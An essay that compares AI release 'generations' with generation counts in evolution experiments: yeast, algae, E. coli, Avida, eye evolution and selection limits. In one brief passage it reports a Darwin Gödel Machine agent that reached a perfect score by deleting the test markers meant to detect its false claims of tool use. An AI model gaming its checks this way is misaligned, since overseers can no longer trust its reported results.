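Branching clusters that look like snowflakes took over all ten populations within 60 transfers. They also took over five more populations in a second experiment. Ratcliff and colleagues give the time in transfers, but Herron and colleagues put it at under 300 generations, or about five generations a day. The earliest clusters that Ratcliff and colleagues examined came from transfers 14 to 28, or roughly generations 70 to 140.

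A yeast cell reproduces by growing a bud, which normally breaks off. In these strains the bud stays attached, so snowflakes form by cell division rather than by separate cells clumping together. The cells of a cluster are therefore nearly identical genetically, and their reproductive interests hardly conflict. In a test over one day's growth and settling, snowflakes had about 34 per cent higher fitness than single cells. Without the settling, their fitness seemed to be about 10 per cent lower.

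Snowflakes also reproduce as clusters. One cluster filmed by Ratcliff and colleagues had to grow for five hours before a branch broke away, and new branches started at less than half their parent's size. Over further transfers, the share of cells that killed themselves rose, though never above about 2 per cent. They used a mechanism that single-celled yeast already had. Dead cells make weak points where a branch can come off. Between transfers 14 and 60, the offspring in one line shrank from 40 per cent of the parent's size to under 20 per cent, which lets a large cluster produce more of them. This is a very simple division of labour, in which a few cells give up their own descendants and the cluster has more offspring.

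The first step was quick partly because it needed little genetic change. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* attributes the snowflake form to a single mutation, which disables the gene ACE2, and reports that snowflakes can evolve in as little as seven days. At five generations a day, that is about 35 generations, twice as many as there are version numbers in the GPT line.

Another yeast that has been evolving separately for around 100 million years gave similar results. In *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, clusters appeared in all ten populations within ten daily rounds of settling, or about 70 generations.

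Some biologists suspect that yeast evolves many-celled forms more easily because its distant ancestors may have been many-celled fungi. The single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas* has no many-celled ancestors. Herron and colleagues grew five populations of this alga with *Paramecium*, a tiny filter-feeding predator. After 50 weekly transfers, or about 750 generations, many-celled forms had evolved in two of the five populations, and in none of the populations without predators.

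The results varied even within a population. Some strains formed neat clusters of eight cells, others formed irregular lumps, and some from the same flasks still lived as single cells. Three strains released many-celled offspring, the largest with 64 cells. In a later test with a different predator, single-celled strains suffered about two and a half times as much predation as the clusters. The clustered strains kept their new form for four years in the laboratory without predators.

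The fastest result with algae dates from 1998, when Martin Boraas and colleagues reported that another green alga, *Chlorella*, had evolved small colonies, typically of eight cells, after they added a predatory flagellate (a single-celled swimmer with a whip-like tail). According to Herron and colleagues, this happened within 100 generations in about 70 per cent of the populations tested.

These figures somewhat understate how many generations a transition typically takes, because they come only from populations that made it. Three of Herron's five populations did not evolve multicellularity in 750 generations under predation. When Ratcliff and colleagues selected *Chlamydomonas* for fast settling instead, one population in ten evolved clusters. Herron and colleagues add that multicellularity must have failed to appear in many other experiments with microbes.

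The organisms also already had much of what they needed to form clusters. Wild *Chlamydomonas* forms temporary clusters under certain kinds of stress, and its descendants in the experiment formed them permanently. Yeast already reproduced by budding and only had to lose the final separation. Each of Ratcliff's tubes also held about a billion cells, so a mutation that occurs once in ten million divisions would turn up about a hundred times a day. It took 35 generations for one useful defect to arise and spread in an organism that already had billions of years of evolution behind it.

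### From a cluster to a body

A longer experiment, begun in 2018, measures what happens after the first step. In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) deleted the ACE2 gene at the start, so every population began as snowflakes of around 100 cells, and then selected for fast settling every day. Five populations could not use oxygen, five could use it but could also live on sugar without it, and five depended on it.

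After 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations, clusters in the populations without oxygen use were visible to the naked eye. Their average radius had grown from 16 to 434 micrometres. That is a factor of 27, or about 20,000 in volume, and the average cluster had around 450,000 cells. (Most of the biomass is in clusters that split and regrow every day, so the number of clusters has to double about as often as the number of cells. The two generation counts nearly agree here, unlike in humans.)

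The clusters also became more than 10,000 times tougher, going from weaker than gelatin to about as strong and tough as wood. The individual cells grew longer, from about 1.2 times their width to 2.7 times, but not stiffer. At first, the longer cells packed together more loosely, which put less strain on the bonds between them. Later, the branches grew around one another, so a cluster held together even after some bonds snapped.

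This is a large change for 3,000 generations. Evans and colleagues estimate that land mammals needed at least 10 million generations to increase five-thousandfold in mass. But a mammal's heart, bones and lungs have to keep working together at every size along the way, whereas a yeast cluster has no organs to adjust.

The ten populations that used oxygen grew only about sixfold in volume, despite the same 600 rounds of selection. Bozdag and colleagues attribute this to scarce oxygen, which doesn't reach the inner cells of a large cluster well, so the disadvantages of growing larger outweigh the benefits. Yeast that cannot use oxygen doesn't face this problem. The result gives some support to the idea that low oxygen held back large bodies in the distant past, although *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* says that settling in a tube is not meant to copy any particular condition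 in nature.

*Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) followed the ten populations that could live without oxygen through 1,000 rounds, or about 5,000 generations. The ancestor had two copies of each chromosome, but by day 50 yeast with four copies already predominated in all ten populations. Cells with twice as much DNA are bigger and longer, so they make bigger clusters.

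Tong and colleagues also built four-copy yeast and let it compete with two-copy yeast under settling selection. The four-copy share rose from 53 to 82 per cent in three days. The ratio of four-copy to two-copy yeast grew by a factor of about 4, which at five generations a day is an advantage of roughly 10 per cent per generation. Starting from one cluster among the 400,000 in a typical early population, yeast with that advantage would reach half the population in about 139 generations, or 28 days. Predominance by day 50 fits this estimate well and leaves about three weeks for the doubling to occur.

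In the five populations that used oxygen, the doubling accounted for essentially all the growth in cluster size over 1,000 days. Their clusters reached the new size within the first 200 days and then largely stopped growing, although selection continued for another 4,000 generations. The other five populations changed further, including by gaining and losing individual chromosomes. Of the 25 strains Tong and colleagues found that had lost their large size again, 24 had altered chromosome numbers, usually for only one or two chromosomes.

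The timing in one population is uncertain. Bozdag and colleagues report visible clusters in all five of these populations by day 600, but the strain that Tong and colleagues isolated from one of them that day was still microscopic. Tong and colleagues date that population's large size to between days 600 and 1,000.

The yeast still lacks most of what people associate with an animal or a plant, including tissues and a coordinated plan of growth. Bozdag and colleagues describe it as undifferentiated, meaning that its cells have no distinct types and their size and shape do not depend on their position in the cluster. Dozens of lineages have become multicellular in nature, but Bozdag and colleagues count only five that produced complex bodies: animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae.

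Fast growth in size is an unreliable sign of progress towards a new individual. In *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, yeast that forms clumps from separate cells improved its settling speed twelvefold in 24 weeks, while snowflake yeast improved only 1.3-fold. But clumps can bring together unrelated cells with conflicting evolutionary interests, which makes them a poor starting point for a multicellular individual.

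In nature, the step from simple to complex life took far longer than any experiment has run. Between 75 and 275 million years separate the common ancestor of living animals from the oldest accepted animal fossils. Nobody knows the generation times of those animals, but one generation a year would give 75 to 275 million generations, and one a month would give up to about three billion. For complex cells, nobody can tell how much of the time they were evolving and how much passed without progress towards them, because no undisputed intermediate form survives.

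### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest laboratory record of cumulative selection comes from the bacterium *E. coli*. On 24 February 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve nearly identical populations in flasks of sugar solution. Apart from some interruptions, researchers have since kept them growing by transferring one hundredth of each population to fresh solution every day. The bacteria passed 2,000 generations within the first year.

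Barrick (2025) reports in *Return of the coli* that the experiment restarted at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025 at 82,000 generations and the team froze samples of generation 82,500 that November. At the usual pace and without further interruptions, the count would be about 85,000 in early December 2026.

The bacteria have kept improving for a surprisingly long time. Lenski's team thawed samples from 41 points in the experiment and made bacteria from different generations compete. As The Scientist's *Ever Evolving E. coli* reported in 2013, they found no sign of an upper limit to fitness. Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* describes the best fit to the first 50,000 generations as a power law, which has the form:

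w = (1 + bt)ᵃ

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor, t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Under this formula fitness keeps rising, but ever more slowly, so an early generation in the experiment raised fitness far more than a late one. Once t is large, each doubling of the number of generations raises fitness by the same proportion. For example, the proportional gain between generations 25,000 and 50,000 should take another 50,000 generations to repeat.

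A different kind of change appeared in one flask after about 31,000 generations, when the bacteria began to eat citrate. The flasks contain citrate as well as sugar, and it helps the bacteria take up iron, but *E. coli* normally cannot eat it when oxygen is present. Blount, who studied the change, reports that the early citrate eaters were not very good at it and that the population grew several-fold only after generation 33,000.

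By then the other populations had also had many chances to evolve citrate use. Billions of mutations had occurred in each population, according to the abstract of a 2008 paper by Blount and colleagues, reprinted in The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008). Leon, D'Alton and colleagues note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment...* (2018) that after thirty years citrate use had still evolved in only one of the twelve populations.

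Blount and colleagues tested whether the citrate eaters arose through one extremely rare mutation or depended on earlier changes. They thawed bacteria from different points in that population's history and let them evolve again. If a single rare mutation was enough, the ancestor should have been as likely to produce citrate eaters as its later descendants. But they found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or 9 trillion from the first 15,000 generations. Later bacteria produced new citrate eaters, which suggests that some preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000.

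Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute that this seemingly strong evidence shows some abilities need very many generations. In 2016, they and Dustin Van Hofwegen had grown *E. coli* on citrate with little or no other food. Bacteria that could eat citrate appeared in as few as 12 generations, and mutations that refined the ability followed within about 100.

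The two results are compatible. *E. coli* already has a gene for carrying citrate into the cell, which it normally uses only without oxygen, so the basic change is to switch that gene on when oxygen is present. In Lenski's flasks, a cell that could eat a little citrate still had to compete for sugar against rapidly improving rivals, and the daily transfer discarded 99 per cent of the culture. Leon and colleagues argue that the ability could take hold only in a lineage that could still benefit from it once this competition had eased. In the 2016 cultures, cells that couldn't use citrate had almost nothing to eat. The same species thus took a dozen generations in one experiment and 31,000 in the other to evolve much the same ability, depending on how strongly conditions favoured cells that could use citrate.

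Lenski's bacteria have remained single cells for more than 80,000 generations, which is unsurprising because nothing in their flasks favours clusters. A large generation count is therefore a poor predictor of a major transition.

### A logic function in Avida

Computer simulations allow a cleaner test of what generations contribute, because researchers can change the rewards while keeping everything else the same. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, a simulated world much like Tierra, in which programs copy themselves with random errors and those that run faster leave more descendants.

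The first program could only copy itself. The researchers gave extra processor time to any program that could perform one of nine logic functions on pairs of numbers, with larger rewards for harder functions. The hardest, called EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit in binary and marks the places where they agree. Avida has no built-in instruction for this, and the shortest solution the researchers knew needed 19 instructions.

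EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, in runs of roughly 16,000 generations. In one lineage that the researchers traced step by step, it appeared after 111 changes to the program. Many of those changes had earned rewards for simpler functions, and EQU reused parts of the code. A few were harmful when they occurred, and at least one of these was necessary for later changes.

Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it. The programs had as much time and as many mutations as before, but partial successes earned no reward, so selection did not preserve them. Random typing fails for the same reason in Dawkins's example, although Avida has no target string and any working solution counts.

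The result fits the argument that complex features need cumulative selection. It also limits what a generation count can show, since EQU evolved in nearly half the populations under one set of rewards and in none under the other over the same number of generations.

### What twenty generations leave room for

The table converts the number of generations in each biological case into calendar time, using the pace of twenty AI releases since 2018 and the pace of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search rounds. The search figures assume that every round adds a generation to the same lineage, which seldom happens in real searches.

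| What evolved | Generations | At one release every 5 months | At one search round every 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake yeast, fastest case | about 35 | 15 years | 6 days |
| *Chlorella* colonies | up to 100 | 42 years | 17 days |
| *Chlamydomonas* clusters | about 750 | 310 years | 4 months |
| Yeast clusters visible to the eye | about 3,000 | 1,250 years | 16 months |
| Citrate use in Lenski's flask | about 31,000 | 13,000 years | 14 years |

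Twenty generations is below the figure in every row of the table, but only slightly below the first. In the yeast experiments, twenty generations took four days, and some populations had snowflakes after seven days. A low generation count is therefore weak evidence that an AI lineage cannot have taken a first step towards a major transition. Ruling that out would require looking at how the systems reproduce.

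A count of twenty generations is better evidence against a long series of small improvements. The four-copy yeast had a 10 per cent advantage, so after twenty generations one such cluster in 400,000 would have become about six in 400,000. The first important change in the yeast that eventually grew visible bodies would still have been hard to find. A lineage evolving by similar steps, under similar selection, could not have changed much in that time.

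That conclusion depends on the size of the steps. Once Bozdag and colleagues understood how the yeast had become so large, they tried to build a large one themselves by deleting three more genes from the original snowflake yeast, which already lacked ACE2. Two of the deletions made the cells longer, and the third mainly strengthened the bonds between them. One of the three genes had not mutated in any of the evolved strains they sequenced. The new yeast formed well-developed clusters visible to the naked eye without any of the 600 rounds of selection.

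## How much change one generation can bring

The number of generations a change takes depends on how much change each generation adds, and many well-known generation counts are based on an assumed amount per generation.

### From a flat patch to an eye

In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long a flat patch of light-sensitive cells would take to evolve into an eye with a lens, like a fish's. They divided the change in shape into steps of 1 per cent, such as a slightly deeper cup or a slightly narrower opening. Each step let the animal see a little more sharply. The sequence took 1,829 steps, which multiply to a factor of about 80 million (1.01¹⁸²⁹), enough to stretch a 10-centimetre rod to 8,000 kilometres.

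To turn steps into generations, they used the breeder's equation, which predicts how far selection moves the average of a trait in one generation:

R = h² × i × σ

R is the change in the average, and σ is the trait's standard deviation. The intensity of selection, i, is how many standard deviations the chosen parents' average lies above the population's. The heritability, h², is the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. In Haldane's pure line h² is zero, so breeding from the heaviest animals does not raise the average weight.

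Nilsson and Pelger cautiously set the standard deviation at 1 per cent of the trait's size, the selection intensity at 0.01 and the heritability at 0.5, so the trait changes by 0.005 per cent per generation. At that rate, an 80-million-fold change takes ln(80 million) / ln(1.00005), or about 364,000 generations.

The 1,829 steps come from the geometry of the eye, but the 364,000 generations come from the assumed 0.005 per cent. Other assumptions give very different totals for the same eye:

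| Change per generation | Generations to the finished eye |
|---|---|
| 0.005% (Nilsson and Pelger) | 364,000 |
| 0.1% | 18,200 |
| 1% | 1,829 |
| 10% | 191 |
| 100% (doubling) | 26 |

To finish evolving in twenty generations, the eye would have to change by a factor of about 2.5 in each generation. No animal population could change that much, but an engineer might make a change that large between one camera model and the next.

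The estimate also covers only part of what an eye needs. *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour* (Nilsson, 2009) distinguishes the evolution of an organ's shape from that of its molecules, cell structures and cell types. Many genes influence shape, so it varies almost continuously within a population and selection nearly always has variation to act on. The proteins that react to light change in separate jumps. Most mutations in them are harmful or make no difference, so progress depends heavily on which mutations happen to occur. The 1994 calculation began with cells that could already detect light, so it left out the time needed for useful mutations in these proteins to occur.

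*Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes a program that lets people vary the assumptions. Its preliminary results support the original estimate, though the paper mentions the same restriction to geometry as a possible limitation.

### Foxes bred for tameness

A strict breeder can change a trait by far more than 0.005 per cent in a generation. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. His team tested how each fox reacted to people, and usually let no more than about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females breed.

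Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev's death, reported the results in 1999. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups were in the tamest class, those that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. By the twentieth, the share was 35 per cent.

The breeder's equation shows why the foxes became tame so quickly. When only the tamest 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females breed, the parents average about 1.7 standard deviations above the population mean in tameness. Trut estimated that about 35 per cent of the variation in the foxes' reactions to people was genetic. Multiplying the two figures shows that tameness should have risen by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or about 12 over twenty generations. The horse teeth Haldane studied took 16 million years to change by 10.6 standard deviations.

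The true response was probably smaller, because strict selection gradually uses up the genetic differences it depends on. The foxes' ancestors came from Canadian fur farms, where breeders had handled foxes for decades, and some were already fairly calm around people. Belyaev's selection made existing tendencies common and combined them, so tameness did not first have to arise by mutation.

If the eye's shape responded to selection as strongly as the foxes' behaviour did, it would change by about 0.6 per cent per generation, and the eye would be complete in about 3,000 generations. But that would need a steady supply of new variation, since no population starts with enough for an 80-million-fold change. Twenty generations of breeding can transform an animal's behaviour but are too few to build a new organ.

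### The cost of replacing a gene

Strong selection on one trait leaves less room for selection on others. Haldane illustrated this in 1957 with the peppered moth. He calculated that if ten other independently inherited traits had been selected as strongly as colour, only about one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived, and the species would probably have died out.

Haldane then asked how many deaths it takes to replace one gene with a better version. For organisms with a single set of genes, the answer takes a few lines. Suppose a share p of the population has the better version, and the rest suffer a disadvantage s. In each generation selection removes about s(1 − p) of the population, while p rises by about s·p(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives 1/p deaths for each unit of increase, and adding these up from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives:

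total deaths ≈ ln(1/p₀) × population size

The total number of deaths does not depend on the disadvantage s, because stronger selection replaces the gene in fewer generations but kills more of the population in each one. If the better version starts in one individual in 10,000, total deaths are about nine times the population size.

For animals with two copies of each gene, the total number of deaths needed to replace one gene variant with another is often larger, and Haldane settled on 30 times the population as typical. He doubted that a species could usually sustain the loss of more than about 10 per cent of each generation to selection. At that rate, one replacement takes 300 generations, so 20 generations would account for a fifteenth of the deaths it requires. Two species that differ in 1,000 genes would need 300,000 generations to diverge.

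Later work has weakened Haldane's limit. He measured deaths against an ideal individual with the best version of every gene, and such an individual usually does not exist. One death can also remove several bad variants at once, so the same number of deaths can produce more genetic change. Recent studies of experimental plant populations found that selection accounted for far more than 10 per cent of deaths.

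If AI developers make 1,000 candidate systems and keep one, they discard 99.9 per cent of a generation without risking extinction, because they can copy the survivor as often as they like. Their limit is the computing power needed to make and test the candidates.

### How many bits selection can supply

AI systems have no genes, so counting replaced genes is of little use for measuring how much they change, but information can be measured in both genomes and AI systems. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. DNA has four letters, so selection that fixes a particular letter at one position in the genome supplies two bits.

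In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura defined genetic information by how unlikely a set of genes would be to arise by chance. He found that it accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses while better genes replace worse ones. His value for that loss implies about 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, that comes to about 145 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began, which roughly agrees with Kimura's own estimate of around 100 million.

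Later the British physicist David MacKay argued that sexual reproduction allows much faster gains. In his model, a population gains at most about one bit of information per generation if mutation is the only source of variation. If parents also mix their genes, the gain in bits can approach the square root of the number of places in the genome that affect fitness.

The reason is that mixing genes restores variation. In a genome with a million such places, each equally likely to hold a good or a bad version, the number of good versions has a standard deviation of 500. If only the better half of the population breeds, the average rises by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 400 good versions. The offspring receive new mixtures of their parents' genes, so the next generation varies almost as much and selection can raise the average again. Without mixing, the descendants of the best individual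 soon take over, and further improvement depends on new mutations.

MacKay's result depends on each gene adding its own fixed amount to fitness. Real genes often help only in combination, and mixing genes can break up good combinations as easily as it makes them. This is a serious objection to applying the square-root figure to real animals, though it does not re-establish the old limit.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that holds however genes interact. For a population of N individuals that reproduce asexually:

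information gained per generation ≤ N × C, where C = Σ x·w·log₂(w)

Here x is the share of the population with a given set of genes, and w is their number of offspring relative to the average. C measures how unequally the population reproduces. If everyone leaves the same number of offspring, w is 1 for every set of genes, its logarithm is zero, and selection contributes nothing. If selection acts on both parents of each offspring, the limit doubles.

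Kimura and his contemporaries had in effect put the limit at C itself, which is N times lower, because they assumed strong selection, which can fall far short of the full limit. If only one individual in N reproduces, C is log₂(N) and the formula allows N × log₂(N) bits. But the population gains only log₂(N) bits, because all the offspring have the same parent and so repeat the same choice. Weak selection on many genes spreads its effect over many different choices and can come close to the full limit.

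Hledík and colleagues calculate that a sexual population with 10,000 breeding individuals and a C of only 0.03 could in theory gain 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, in about a million generations. The older limit would have allowed only 30,000 bits in that time. They think humans are unlikely to have evolved this fast, since some selection was strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

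### Keeping one in k

Large AI models are closer to the wasteful case, because developers usually keep one candidate and discard the rest. When each round has only one parent, a simple argument puts an upper limit on what selection can achieve.

Suppose a developer makes k variants and keeps the one with the best score. Take any property that a single variant has with probability p. The chance that at least one of the k variants has it is at most k × p, so the chance that the chosen variant has it cannot be higher than that either. One round of selection can therefore make an outcome at most k times more likely than it was by chance, which is a gain of log₂(k) bits. If each round starts from the winner of the last, the factors multiply, so t rounds make an outcome at most kᵗ times more likely:

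information from selection ≤ t × log₂(k)

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post, applies the same reasoning to animals. If a pair has sixteen young and two survive, selection keeps one in eight, which is three bits per generation. (According to an addendum, a simulation with sexual reproduction did not match the post's broader conclusions, as MacKay's argument would predict.) Dawkins's weasel program also gained about three bits per generation on average, taking 43 generations to find a 133-bit line.

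Picking the best of 1,000 candidates in each of twenty rounds provides at most 20 × 9.97 bits, the earlier figure of about 200. Computers commonly store each of a model's parameters in 16 bits, so 200 bits can specify twelve of them. Making a million candidates per round instead of a thousand only doubles the limit, to about 400 bits. The actual gain is usually smaller because tests are noisy and candidates resemble one another.

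Training gets its information from the data rather than from a choice among variants, so this limit does not apply to it. A GPT-3 batch held up to 3.2 million tokens, each one of about 50,000 possibilities, so it could carry at most 50 million bits. The true figure is much lower because ordinary text is fairly predictable, but even one bit per token would be 3.2 million bits in a single step. The model keeps only some of this, and what it keeps may repeat what it learned from another batch.

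Hledík and colleagues' formula leads to the same conclusion. A model in training has only one successor at each step, so C is zero.

Selection between models can still be important even when it supplies few bits. A choice between two finished models supplies only one bit, but that bit matters a great deal if one model is deceptive and the other is not.

### Learning, searching and waiting

Farmer and Belin predicted in 1990 that inherited learning and deliberate design would make artificial organisms evolve much faster than natural ones. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a mathematical model to work out how much faster. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares three mechanisms in a population whose surroundings suddenly change.

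Their model can be pictured with birds that nest either in a valley or on a hill. In dry years only the valley nests succeed, and in wet years only the hill nests do. Each bird inherits f, its probability of choosing the valley, and p is the probability of a dry year. A lineage that always nests in the valley dies out in the first wet year. In the long run the fastest-growing lineage is one that spreads its risk in proportion to the weather, with f equal to p. Any other lineage loses growth:

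loss = p·ln(p/f) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Near the best value, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between f and p. Cutting the loss to 1 per cent of its starting value therefore means closing about 90 per cent of the gap.

In Lo and Zhao's main example, p rises permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One bird in 10,000 already has the new best value of 0.6, and the rest have 0.4.

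Under Darwinian evolution, no lineage changes its behaviour. The well-adapted birds leave more descendants, so the natural logarithm of their numbers relative to the other birds rises by about 0.081 per generation. They need ln(10,000)/0.081, or about 114 generations, to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population, and for most of that time the population as a whole hardly improves. After that, it takes about 27 more generations to have closed nine tenths of the gap. The total of 141 is close to the 145 that Lo and Zhao found by averaging 200,000 simulated histories.

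This delay in natural selection grows by about 28 generations for each tenfold drop in the good variant's starting frequency. If no bird has the right behaviour to begin with, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutations.

Lamarckian evolution adds inherited learning. In each generation, the badly adapted birds close a tenth of their remaining gap and pass the improvement on to their young. After 22 generations, just under a tenth of the gap is left (0.9²² ≈ 0.098). The birds don't have to wait for a rare lineage to take over, so it hardly matters how rare that lineage was.

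In the third mechanism, which Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, each generation also tries variants of its behaviour before learning. In the main example, a variant closes a random share of the gap, from zero to half. If there are several variants, an outside evaluator picks the one closest to the best value. The table gives the average number of generations each mechanism needs.

| Loss remaining | Natural selection | With inherited learning | With search, 1 variant | With search, 5 variants | With search, 10 variants |
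|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

The reduction from 145 generations to 6.2 supports the view that counting AI generations understates how fast AI can change. If the model were realistic, software could change as much in six generations as it would in about 145 generations of natural selection.

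But inherited learning has the higher long-run rate in this example only if it closes more than about 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation. If it closes 1 per cent, the population takes 223 generations to cut the loss to 1 per cent, longer than with natural selection alone. Slow learning makes birds a little more like the well-adapted ones, which leaves selection with smaller differences to act on.

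Each added variant helps less than the one before. Going from one variant to ten cuts the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9, but going to twenty cuts it only to about 3.7. The time can't fall below three generations however many variants there are, because even the best possible variant closes only half the gap, and learning then closes only a tenth of what remains.

If a single variant could close the whole gap, the gain from search would have no upper limit. The gain from n variants, measured as the average fall in the logarithm of the gap, would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This sum grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n, much like the limit on keeping one in k. When making variants takes work, the number that minimizes total work is therefore often small. If each variant takes a twentieth as much work as a generation of learning, the best number is five in the main example, or nine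 if one variant can close the whole gap.

Developers who mainly want speed may use far more. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI, the agents took about 88 hours to reach a proposed proof that a smooth flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it with the proof checker Lean. If OpenAI had only kept the best of 10,000 attempts, each round of selection would have provided 13 bits, only about 3 more than keeping the best of 1,000. But the agents shared what they found as they worked, so each could build on the others' results.

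### What the model takes for granted

The fall from 22 generations to 6.2 comes entirely from the assumption that every attempt moves in the right direction. Selection contributes nothing, because with one variant per generation the evaluator has nothing to choose between, and log₂(1) is zero. If an attempt were as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it by the same amount, a single attempt would leave the average gap unchanged, and the birds would depend on learning or on a choice among several attempts.

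The assumption is reasonable when the searcher understands the problem. It is much less reasonable for large AI models, whose developers often cannot tell what a change will do until they test it.

The model also has only one trait, and its best value stays fixed after the initial change. In a real system, improving one ability can damage another, as it did in the pigs with extra growth hormone. The model also has no new mutations, so natural selection can find the best behaviour only if the population contains it from the start. Neither 145 nor 6.2 generations is therefore a useful estimate for a complicated trait that no individual has yet. The model describes how a population moves to a known kind of behaviour, so it is better evidence about how fast AI systems adjust than about how fast they could become a new kind of individual.

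Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target value. Learning and search then move the population to that value as quickly as they would have moved it to the right one, and additional variants speed this up. The system keeps improving by the evaluator's measure, but its true loss never falls to zero.

Natural selection eventually corrects the error in the model, because it depends on which birds actually raise young, but the correction can be very slow when the error is small. Suppose the evaluator aims at 0.55 instead of 0.60. The birds that follow it lose only about 6 per cent as much growth as they did at 0.40, so the correctly adapted lineage has an advantage of 0.005 per generation. Starting from one bird in 10,000, that lineage would need about 1,800 generations to reach half the population, compared with 114 if the other birds had learned nothing.

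Something similar happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose builders tried to evolve agents that would stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect these claims.

### How often a change helps

Lo and Zhao assume that every attempt helps, whereas most mutations in organisms are harmful or have no effect. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, tried to measure where AI lies between these extremes. An AI model's architecture is the set of parts in its network and how they connect. Researchers often test an architecture by removing or changing one part and measuring how the model then performs. This is called an ablation, and it is much like what geneticists do when they disable a gene.

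Spiro collected 935 ablations from 161 publications and focused on 568 in which researchers had removed a whole component. Removal made the model worse in 68 per cent of these, made little difference in 19 per cent and improved it in 13 per cent. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, only 1 to 6 per cent of mutations were beneficial.

Spiro attributes the higher figure to engineers trying changes they expect to help instead of mutating at random. But this explanation fits ablations poorly, because researchers usually remove a component to show that the model needs it, so they expect the result to be worse. If removing a component helps, the designers would have done better to leave it out, but that doesn't show how often their new ideas succeed.

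Published ablations may also over-represent successful designs, as Spiro acknowledges. Researchers tend to publish models that worked after dropping many ideas that did not. Those abandoned attempts would be the closest counterpart to an organism's failed mutations.

The share of beneficial ablations also varies with how Spiro gathered them. None of the 140 collected by hand from landmark papers was beneficial, compared with 15.3 per cent of the 795 that a language model extracted from papers automatically. According to Spiro, this is because the hand-collected set contained only removals, while the automated set also included replacements that improved performance.

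This cannot be the whole explanation, because the headline figure of 13 per cent is itself for removals. Thirteen per cent of 568 is about 74 beneficial cases. If all 140 hand-collected cases were removals and none helped, the beneficial share would be zero in that group and 17 per cent (74 of 428) among the cases collected by the automated reader. Landmark papers may describe better-tuned designs than ordinary papers do. The automated reader may also have made mistakes, such as treating a lower error rate as a worse score.

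The similarities Spiro found are somewhat more convincing than the difference. In both AI and organisms, most changes have small effects, a few have very large ones, and harmful changes outnumber helpful ones. Removing a whole component also does more damage than adjusting a setting, just as losing a large piece of DNA is usually worse than changing one letter. Spiro concedes that any system built from interacting parts might show the same pattern, including ordinary software that nobody thinks of as evolving. For most of the organisms, the detailed comparison also relies on data Spiro reconstructed from published summaries.

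Even taken at face value, success rates of 13 per cent for changes to AI designs and 1 to 6 per cent for mutations differ only by a factor of about two to thirteen. That is far too little to make twenty releases equal to thousands of biological generations. But these rates are per change, and one release can combine hundreds of changes that engineers have already tested separately.

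## Whether selection has acted on groups of AI systems

A major transition needs generations of groups as well as of their members. Selection can shape a group as a whole only if groups differ, leave offspring groups and pass on what made them succeed. Members can reproduce for a very long time without their groups meeting these conditions. Lenski's bacteria have gone through more than 80,000 generations of cells, but the flasks have had no generations, because the contents of a successful flask never replace those of a less successful one.

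Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, applies these conditions strictly, drawing on Godfrey-Smith's 2009 account of evolving populations. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey contrasts honeybee colonies with human societies. A colony produces daughter colonies that resemble it, because their bees descend from a single queen. Human societies also differ from one another, and one may expand at another's expense, but they don't leave offspring societies in this way. Rainey compares this expansion to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain.

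It is hard to explain how groups first come to reproduce. Reproduction is a complicated ability, and biologists usually explain complicated abilities by selection. But selection among groups can't begin until the groups reproduce.

### Reeds in a pond

Rainey answers that the surroundings can supply what the groups lack, an idea he and his colleagues call ecological scaffolding. For example, bacteria in a pond might need to live at the surface to get oxygen, and be able to stay there only by clinging to reeds. A single cell settles on each reed and its descendants form a mat. Each mat eventually grows heavy and sinks, and a cell from another mat drifts over and starts a new one on the empty reed.

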